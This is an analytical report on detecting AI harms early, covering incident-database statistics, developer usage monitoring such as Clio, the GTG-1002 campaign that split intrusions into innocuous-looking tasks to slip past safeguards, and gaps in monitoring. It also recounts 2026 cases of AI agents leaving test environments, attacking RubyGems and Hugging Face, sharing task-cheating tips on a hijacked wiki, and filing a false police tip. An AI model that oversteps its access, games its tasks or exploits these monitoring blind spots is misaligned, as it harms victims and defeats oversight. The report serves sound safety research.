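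(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The result slightly understates the database's performance, because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months. Those months could never match, since the official record never fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. In the remaining months, the phases agreed about 33% of the time, against 21% by chance, which is better but still far too weak to guide a regulator.

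In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. In the official record, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the following six months as press coverage surged. The rise was not statistically significant, but an analyst who relied on it would have thought the danger was growing just after a large fleet had left the road.

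#### Dividing by miles driven

For the four years from December 2020, Chen and colleagues could also divide the database's incidents by the miles driven in California. They found 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The monthly count stayed roughly flat as mileage grew, so the rate per mile fell, which suggests that the cars were getting safer.

The fall in the rate may not be real, though. If the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The incidents also came from several jurisdictions, while the miles came only from California. Chen and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not increasing danger, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but these figures don't establish it.

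The longer record gives some support. In one of their models, the count rises significantly from 2014 onward, by about 44% every three years. That comes to roughly three and a half times as many incidents by the end of the period, while deployment grew about a hundredfold. Part of the difference could come from journalists losing interest in minor crashes once the cars became familiar.

#### What expert readers added

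Chen and colleagues learned more from reading the entries than from running statistics on them. They excluded Tesla incidents, because a human driver was supposed to be supervising, and looked for changes in who was operating where. They identified Waymo's first collision in February 2016, Cruise's arrival on California's roads in June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They take this as evidence that expert readers can find turning points that the statistics miss.

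The test was not blind, since the same researchers had also analysed the official collision reports. In interpreting the results, they also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents mostly follow mileage. This is reasonable for a taxi service, but applied to a new AI model it takes for granted that the danger per use has not risen, when it may jump on the day of release.

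### Deepfakes, where nobody counts the uses

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so there is no equivalent of miles driven. Chen and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a substitute, they measured the popularity of eight deepfake programs by the stars users gave them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They halved each star's weight every two years because old tools fall out of use. To allow for media attention, they used the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They then looked for periods with more incidents than tool popularity and media attention would predict.

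The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The series corrected for exposure shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. The correction appears to have revealed the change about a year before it was obvious in the raw count.

But the researchers found the shift by looking back over the whole series, including the surge. An analyst in the spring of 2022 would have had only a few months of slightly unusual data and no way to know that the change would last. The date is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis to test their weighting of the stars, the break fell in February 2022 with faster rates of decay and in September 2021 with the original rate. Dividing the series more finely gives two upward steps, in October 2021 and January 2023.

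From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. But under the finer division, the corrected risk was back near its long-run average because the programs had gained so many stars. Deepfake tools may have become less harmful per user, or many people may have starred the programs without ever running them. Chen and colleagues leave the question open. They note that their method gives an academic demonstration the same weight as a fraud worth millions.

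### Asking a narrower question

"Are AI incidents increasing?" is too vague to answer because it doesn't specify who is harmed, by what, or out of how many opportunities for harm. Mengesha and colleagues therefore start with a monitoring question in a fixed form: how many risk events occur in a given period among specified subjects who have a specified opportunity to be harmed? They tell prospective users to allow one to two hours to evaluate a question.

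The analyst then estimates the total harm and the exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank evidence in four tiers:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. An estimate put together from several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate at all, if the range spans more than a factor of a hundred or the experts cannot agree.

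The final result gets the lower of the confidence levels for harm and exposure, so excellent data on harm cannot make up for a guess about exposure. Incident databases usually give only a minimum for harm, since the true amount cannot be less than the recorded amount.

The last step compares how fast harm and exposure have grown. If harm has grown more slowly than exposure, each use has become safer. The comparison gives four trajectories, and a fifth label, "unclassifiable", covers cases where the evidence is too weak.

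| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure growing** | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: urgent attention |
| **Exposure shrinking** | Receding: continue the current strategy | Concentrating: targeted protection |

#### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example concerns American users who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It compares how many times the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

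The database results were confusing. A search of the OECD's monitor found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. A language-model search of the AI Incident Database found two matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The model's estimate of the 2025 harm was between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, nearly all of them from two entries about broad patterns. One of those entries was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

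Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated the totals from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From traffic figures, the researchers estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Applying the 0.15% rate to all these users gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

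OpenAI had also published how often different models gave an undesired response in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers read the figures as about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. From these rates they calculated 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds, but their share of all such difficult conversations fell from 60% to about 33%, so the trajectory is "mitigating".

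To allow for error, they drew many random values around each estimate, assuming the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of 2 and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. By their formulas, the share of bad conversations falls in about four draws out of five. The method moves some weight to "unclassifiable" because the share rises in other draws. The final weights were 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

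The weakest assumption is probably that OpenAI's figures apply to every chatbot. If a third of the 2025 conversations were with other companies' chatbots, which had also failed 60% of the time in 2024 and did not improve, there would have been about 5 million bad conversations in 2025. Their share would be about 42%, still down from 60%. The classification would stay the same, but it depends on OpenAI having graded its own models fairly. OpenAI also graded them on "challenging" conversations, so the absolute numbers may be too high even if the trend is right.

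"Mitigating" is a poor label for a year in which an estimated 1.6 million more conversations went badly than the year before. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers never to look at the label without the underlying numbers. Regulators need the share to decide whether the technology is improving and the total to decide how many crisis counsellors to fund.

#### Where the method gives no answer

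The method is more decisive with better data, and it found a clearer trend in two years of compulsory reports than in four years of news-based incidents. American federal rules require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars, and reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage, partly extrapolated from Waymo's announcements, rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 reported crashes per million miles. The method assigns a 91% probability to "mitigating".

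Adjusting incident counts for growth in use mostly fails for deliberate harm. The telecommunications company Verizon, in its annual survey of data breaches, recorded 117 breaches at large financial firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large firms probably reflects changes in who supplied Verizon with data. Nobody knows how many attacks failed or how many attackers used AI, so Mengesha and colleagues label AI-enabled cyberattacks on these firms unclassifiable. They also label deepfake investment scams unclassifiable.

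This is a serious limitation for early warning, because catastrophic misuse is also deliberate and failed attempts at it are even less likely to become public. Mengesha and colleagues also accept that their method will not identify new ways of causing harm, because someone has to think of the monitoring question first.

### How much a clean record proves

Sometimes the count is zero. Suppose that people have used a model n times without a catastrophe, and that each use independently has a probability p of causing one. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np ≈ 3, so with 95% confidence

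p < 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is also where the 5% limit for sixty harmless breakouts came from in the precursor model.

After a billion uses without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is 3 in a billion uses. If people use the model another billion times next year, that bound still allows an average of three catastrophes in that year. The number of uses cancels out, so a year without a catastrophe can only rule out rates above about three a year, whether people used the model a million times or a billion.

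The rule also assumes that every use carries the same risk. If only twenty of the billion uses came from people who wanted to build a biological weapon and had the means to try, the bound for people like them would be 3/20, or 15%, and the other 999,999,980 uses would not lower it.

As with the agents' breakouts, the record applies to only one model. When the developer releases a successor, n goes back to zero, because a billion harmless uses of the old model are no evidence about what the new one can do.

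### How long it takes to notice a doubling

Now suppose that serious events do occur, about once a year, and that analysts know this rate exactly. A new generation of models doubles it. The analysts want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling.

Detecting a doubling from one event a year to two takes about nine years. Over that period, the old rate would produce nine events on average and the new one eighteen. If the alarm is raised at fifteen events, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%, and the chance of catching a real doubling is just under 80%. Over a much shorter period, the likely counts overlap too much to tell the two rates apart.

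Developers replace their models far more often than that, so the rate would change before anyone could measure it. Analysts would also rarely know the old rate exactly, and estimating it would lengthen the wait.

The time needed to confirm a rise in the rate of events shrinks in proportion as events become more common. With ten events a year, a doubling takes about eleven months to confirm, and with a hundred a year, about five weeks. This is a good reason to collect near misses as well as harms, provided the near misses share a causal path with the danger. Larger increases also take less time to detect. If the rate rose tenfold from one a year, two events within about four months would be enough to raise the alarm, but that would be too late if the events were catastrophes.

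### How drug regulators find signals

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes how manufacturers must report adverse events to the US Food and Drug Administration, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. Under-reporting can persist in voluntary schemes even when the law protects those who report. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug.

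Regulators partly get around the missing number by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose liver damage makes up 40 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug, or 4%, but 1% of the reports about all other drugs. The ratio of the two shares, here 4, is the proportional reporting ratio. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when there are at least three such reports, the ratio is 2 or more, and a statistical test shows that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

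This ratio corrects for growth in use. If three times as many people take the drug and every kind of report about it triples, the ratio stays at 4. But a newspaper story about liver damage can prompt extra reports that raise the ratio, and a side effect common to every drug on the market won't produce a high one. A high ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm.

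Incident reporting had a well-known success with RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. American regulators licensed it in late August 1998. By early July 1999, the country's voluntary reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of infants whose bowel had folded in on itself, a rare and dangerous condition. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine's use in mid-July, ten and a half months after licensing, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

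RotaShield was in some ways an easy case because the condition was unusual and often followed soon after a dose, so doctors had reason to connect the two. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, and it stayed on sale in the United States for more than five years before a clinical trial led its maker to withdraw it in 2004. Many of AI's everyday harms are more like those of Vioxx. Fraud and suicide existed long before chatbots, and a database entry rarely shows what would have happened without the chatbot.

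An AI version of the reporting ratio would need many more reports, and each would have to name the model and its version. With 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, most combinations of model and harm would have one entry or none. The 15 RotaShield reports all concerned the same product, whereas a developer might have updated a chatbot several times in those ten months.

For vaccines, American officials also have the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses health records and so shows how many people received each dose. Analysts can test the data repeatedly as records accumulate, using methods that correct for the added risk of false alarms. Gailmard and colleagues cite studies in which this approach made detection faster and more powerful. The public AI databases have no similar records. The nearest equivalent would be developers' own logs of how people use their models.

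### Which risks the databases can track

Public incident databases work best for harms that are frequent, visible and easy to attribute to AI, and when someone also measures how much the AI is used. Self-driving cars come closest to meeting these conditions. Chatbot failures in mental-health conversations can also qualify, but the databases mostly provide examples and a minimum count, and the trend has to come from developers' figures. For deepfake fraud, the entries show that the problem exists and is large, but not whether each attempt is becoming more dangerous.

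AI agents that exceed their limits are a harder case. If such events happen a hundred times a year, analysts could confirm a doubling within weeks. But many happen inside the company that built the agent, where journalists don't hear about them. How useful a database is for tracking these events therefore depends largely on what developers disclose, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

The first AI-assisted biological attack, or the first AI-assisted attack on a power grid, would probably appear in the databases only after it happened, because any earlier attempts would be few and hidden. Until then, the count would be zero whether or not the danger existed.

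A single entry can still be valuable when it describes something new. One well-documented account of a model supplying a step that an attacker had been unable to complete would matter more than a 20% rise in the annual total.

Chen and colleagues propose using their phases to decide where regulators should spend their time. Types of incident that are rare or have never occurred may need only passive scanning, while regulators would assign investigators immediately to those that are expanding rapidly. This makes sense for harms that grow with adoption, but it would give engineered pandemics the least attention until the first one occurred.

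## Watching how released models are used

The company that runs a model can see attempted misuse as it happens, even when the attempt fails, and also knows how many conversations are harmless. Usage monitoring could therefore supply the records of near misses and the exposure figures that public databases lack.

### From classifiers to investigators

Monitoring starts with automated classifiers, which can block a reply or flag the conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared the classifiers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with a language model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers mostly agreed with the ratings, but they wrongly flagged some people who wanted help with their CVs and some Dungeons & Dragons players discussing a monster's combat statistics. They also flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group of requests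 for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence.

Classifiers also detect only what their designers thought to look for. Clio, the system the paper is named after, searches for patterns that nobody specified in advance. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar lists. A model then gives each group a title and description and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. On 19,476 invented conversations, Clio reproduced the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

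For research on ordinary use, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description contains private information. Anthropic drops both protections for safety work, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

One safety run of Clio turned up many accounts used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and removed them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then ran Clio to look for harms its testers had not anticipated.

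Clio is much less helpful for catastrophic risks. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for identifying a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations.

Reviewers can also look at everything an account does. In April 2026, Anthropic found a company using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In two weeks, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had signed up for a service presented as fully human. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so a classifier that read one conversation at a time was unlikely to detect the fraud.

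Human investigators take on the serious cases. Their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. They work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, and sometimes passes information to governments and other AI companies. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse.

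### What a blocked request can reveal

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed work at a military research institute to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and evading immunity. Anthropic's investigators then looked further and found an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

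Public databases almost never record this sort of precursor. The request failed and harmed nobody, but it led investigators to a group of users. It is less clear what the request was a precursor to, because similar research can lead to vaccines and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies, but the platform's operator regained access within days and the virus research continued to advance.

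In another case, a researcher used Anthropic's models over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block such requests, so the researcher used older, weaker models, which Anthropic thinks provided mainly clerical help. The delay in detecting this use mattered less because the models were less capable.

Developers' threat reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic chose the cases it published because they were notable and new, and no developer can report the cases it missed. The reports are more useful for showing what kinds of misuse have become possible. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

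### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' computers. The company labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it.

The attackers had built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to be running defensive security tests. Claude mapped the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. A human might spend ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude several hours. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

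The disguise got individual requests past the safeguards, but the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several a second.

Anthropic's report doesn't give a start date for the campaign. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an account of a December 2025 congressional hearing, Lee writes that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Building the framework must have taken additional time beforehand.

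The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after it discovered the operation, it mapped the group's activity, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. If it banned an account on the tenth day, the group could have been attacking through that account for more than three weeks. Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It published its report in November, about two months after the discovery.

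#### What outsiders doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to recognise an attacker. He also thought the techniques were standard and that existing tools could detect them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

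Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in. Klein agreed that people had done the hardest part, building the framework, but estimated that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work.

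A commentary in SC Media noted that Anthropic's report did not explain how the company had concluded that the Chinese state was behind the attack, and that no government had publicly confirmed this. Some accounts overstated the attack's scale. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic's report says that the group targeted roughly 30.

Most of these criticisms concern how new the attack was and who was behind it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a doubt that matters more for early warning. She argued that a state with its own private models had little reason to use Claude for spying unless it wanted the world to notice. If she is right, we can learn little from the case about attackers who want to stay hidden. But the group disguised its requests and, according to Lee, hid its location, which seems unlikely if it wanted to be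 caught.

#### Why sustained attacks are easier to catch

The GTG-1002 case is still the best evidence that usage monitoring can catch dangerous use by a few actors. An incident database would have had nothing to record until a victim went public. Each target could see only the activity on its own network, while Anthropic could connect the activity across all 30 targets.

The large number of requests made this case much easier to detect. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of an attacker's disguised requests and 0.1% of an innocent programmer's. After 1,000 requests each, the attacker has about 50 flags and the programmer has one, so the two are easy to tell apart. But someone who needs to make only ten requests, each with the same 5% chance of being flagged, has a 60% chance of raising no flags. Catching a spy ring that ran for weeks is therefore weak evidence that a developer would catch a person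 who needs help with one missing step of a biological attack.

The case did work as a warning of further attacks. The November report described the attackers' methods, and by September 2026, ten months later, Anthropic reported that the same methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### Finding 100 dangerous users among 1.2 billion

Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms when the people it is meant to detect are very rare. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 are dangerous. A classifier flags 99% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the innocent ones. A second review then keeps 90% of the real cases and 0.1% of the false alarms. The number of dangerous users and the error rates are assumptions, and no developer has shown that it achieves these error rates.

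| Stage | Dangerous users | Innocent users | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 100 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 12 million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | 1.2 million | 1 in about 12,000 |
| Kept by the second review | 89 | 1,200 | 1 in about 14 |

The classifier flags almost everyone it should, but a flag alone is weak evidence. The second review cuts the cases to a manageable number. If each remaining case takes an investigator one working day, the developer needs about 260 investigators, which a large company could afford.

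The drawback is that 11 of the 100 dangerous users get through, ten of them because of the second review. Catching 89% would be a very good result for fraud, but the 11 who are missed matter a great deal when one successful user is enough to cause the harm.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. Raising the classifier's detection rate from 99% to 100% catches one more real case a week, while cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.01% removes more than a million false flags.

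The example also assumes that the second review makes different mistakes from the classifier, but both may flag a legitimate virologist for the same reason. If the second review kept 5% of the false cases instead of 0.1%, about 60,000 innocent users would remain flagged, and only about one case in 670 would be real. Human reviewers can't always tell whether a user means harm, either. Anthropic's investigators examined its biology cases closely and still could not say that anybody did.

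Detection may also be worse than 99%, because dangerous users try to avoid it. If the classifier caught only half of them, the two stages together would find 45 out of 100.

A developer can reduce false alarms by searching a smaller group. Suppose all 100 dangerous users are among 1.2 million people who ask advanced questions about viruses. The same classifier, applied only to this group, would flag 99 dangerous users and about 1,200 innocent ones. That is a slightly better ratio than the second review achieved, and it misses only one dangerous user. Anthropic similarly searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries, and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This approach works only if the dangerous users are in the group the developer searches.

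### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and business plans, and many would not want a stranger to read any of it. In the example above, investigators would open about 1,200 innocent people's cases every week, or some 62,000 a year. A company or government could also use a monitoring system to look for its critics. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the risk to civil liberties and accept that some users will find a system like Clio invasive.

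Their main reply is that machine summaries reduce the need for people to read conversations. When they checked Clio's results from 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the group descriptions. This is encouraging, but if each group contained at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 groups, and by the rule of three the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

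Clio's privacy protections also have no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy, the best-known guarantee of this kind, limits how much one person's data can change what a system reveals. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is difficult to apply to rich written descriptions, so they combine several imperfect protections. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies the extraction of private information from Clio's summaries.

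This reply mostly covers research on ordinary use. To catch a few dangerous people, the developer has to remove some of the protections, because a minimum group size hides small groups of attackers as well as it hides innocent individuals. For safety work, Anthropic instead limits who may see the results, and it does not automatically penalise accounts based on Clio's groups alone. These rules help, but users have to trust the company to follow them.

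Monitoring can reach people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic received live passwords for several Chinese companies in one customer's requests.

A more promising response is to monitor users more closely where the danger is greater. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. A virologist would then give up some privacy for a more capable model, while someone asking about a rash would not have to. Investigators would also have fewer users to search through. But the developer would have to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist, which could shut out researchers at little-known institutions.

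### What developers cannot see

For privacy, some business customers contract for services that keep no record of their conversations. Clio excludes these customers. A classifier may still be able to block a message as it passes through, but investigators can't check later what else the customer asked. Users of the platform in the chikungunya case continued to reach Claude through such services after Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

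People may also use accounts that aren't theirs. Resellers can serve many unrelated customers through one account, which makes its history hard to interpret. In one biology case, a single account served more than a dozen customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. Some attackers use stolen credentials, so their activity seems to come from a legitimate business. One political hacking campaign in 2026 ran this way for a month.

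Splitting work between sessions, accounts or companies has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of malicious users who appeared to rely on several AI models, and the 2026 report of the same title adds that they may use different models at different points in an operation. Each developer then sees only part of the plan, and that part may look harmless. Companies can partly fix this by sharing what they find, as Anthropic did with other developers after several of its investigations, but someone has to become suspicious of one part before anyone looks for the others.

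The final steps of an attack usually happen away from the computer. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and Anthropic learned of it because the group asked Claude why within hours. If the rocket had worked, the group might not have mentioned the test. A developer may therefore hear more about failures than successes, and when a group stops asking about a plot, the plot could have collapsed or moved on to its next stage.

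This list concerns customers, and misbehaviour by a developer's own agents needs separate monitoring of internal use.

The largest gap in monitoring is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anybody can run a copy. When someone runs a copy on their own computer, the developer receives no messages, so it has no log to search and no account to ban. The user can also remove the model's safeguards. The computer worm demonstrated in Toronto relied on open-weight models. Anthropic also found a Chinese military researcher who ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude.

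Copying a model can spread its abilities to other models whose use the original developer cannot monitor. Anthropic says that several Chinese developers secretly collected millions of Claude's answers to train their own models. In its own research, Anthropic found that this method can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the answers concern those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

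Open-weight models also make a developer's own figures harder to interpret. If better monitoring halves the number of dangerous accounts on a service, the missing users may have given up or moved to models that nobody monitors. The developer's records would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart would require evidence from outside the service, such as attacks on companies' networks or suspicious orders for genetic material.

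Misuse of monitored models can still give some warning of how unmonitored ones could be misused, as long as the most capable models remain on services that their developers control. If a developer sees a criminal use its newest model to do something that was impossible a year ago, others will probably be able to do the same with an open-weight model once one catches up. The time it takes to catch up is the lead time, which is useful only if the developer notices the first such use and tells the people who would have to defend against later ones.

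## What the incidents of 2026 showed, who noticed them and how late

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers got into computer systems that nobody had meant them to access. None of these break-ins was a catastrophe, and some did no harm, but they count as precursors. The year's incidents therefore give some idea of how well and how soon people notice precursors.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

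RubyGems is a public library of code for the programming language Ruby. On 5 May 2026 somebody began uploading malicious packages to it, and more than 2,000 followed on 11 and 12 May, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. RubyGems' security team raised the alarm on 12 May, and the service stopped accepting new accounts for four days. RubyGems noticed the attack almost at once but did not know who was behind it.

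Four months later, on 11 September, three outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written the packages, and OpenAI confirmed the incident, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The agents were in a training run on office tasks, such as filling in spreadsheets, and had used RubyGems as a roundabout way to read public web pages. They had also tried to steal users' keys through a flaw that came to light only in July. RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded.

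The researchers could trace the attack largely because the agents did little to hide it. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. The agents had also opened 49 of the same files as another group of OpenAI agents, which had taken over a little-used German wiki in May. That group made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating at their tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. Outside researchers revealed the wiki case in early September. OpenAI had kept it secret while dealing with the Hugging Face attack, according to The Standard.

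The researchers say OpenAI never told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations: OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Better searching would fix the first problem, but if OpenAI chose to stay silent, only a duty to notify victims would fix that.

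### What Anthropic found when it looked back

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own tests in July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. It started with cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations in tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said it had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the internet available.

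Engadget reported that agents from OpenAI and Meta also escaped their test environments because of a misconfiguration by the same partner, Irregular. An analyst who counted these as separate failures at three developers would miss their common cause.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in on 9 September. It also widened the search to tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access, and to less serious behaviour. The wider search found that Mythos 5, a model specialised in cybersecurity, had pulled data from a state agency's website without paying the fee. It also found that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up sighting of a suspect. The model's instructions ruled out logging in or entering personal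 data but did not mention forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

Anthropic's agents also sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2026. The tables below use August 2025, which seems slightly more likely because other accounts of the department's statement also mention August before May.

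### How long each incident took to surface

The "Public" column gives the date outsiders learned that an AI agent was responsible, which could be long after they learned of the damage.

| Event | Date | First to notice | Developer knew | Victim or government told | Public | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | August 2025 and May 2026 | Anthropic | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October | None processed |
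| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic | Late July | — | 30 July | Unauthorised access to real systems |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | 5–12 May | RubyGems, by 12 May | By 11 September | By 11 September, from outside researchers | 11 September | New accounts suspended for four days |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | May | Unclear | Summer | — | By 4 September | Over 15,000 unwanted edits |
| Australian health portal (OpenAI) | June | OpenAI | August | 10 September | September | Unauthorised access to data |
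| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Code run on 41 servers, private code copied |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | July | The institute | — | — | By 26 August | None found |
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Anthropic | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | None; caught as spam |

The BBC report *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) describes the Australian portal data as private. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for the intrusion in September.

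The detection lags are calculated from the dates. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible lags in days. The RubyGems lag is counted from 11 May, when the main attack began.

| Event | Until the developer knew | Until the victim or government knew the cause | Until the public knew the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications, August 2025 | 386–425 | 403–433 | 404–434 |
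| Visa application, May 2026 | 113–152 | 130–160 | 131–161 |
| Three organisations, earliest case | 82–120 | — | 91–120 |
| RubyGems | Up to 123 | Up to 123 | 123 |
| German wiki | — | — | Up to 126 |
| Australian health portal | 32–91 | 72–101 | 72–121 |
| Hugging Face | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | — | — | Up to 56 |
| False murder tip | 72 | 81 | 83 |

The public typically learned of an incident and its cause after about three and a half months. Most of that time passed before the developer noticed the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to tell the police. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable".

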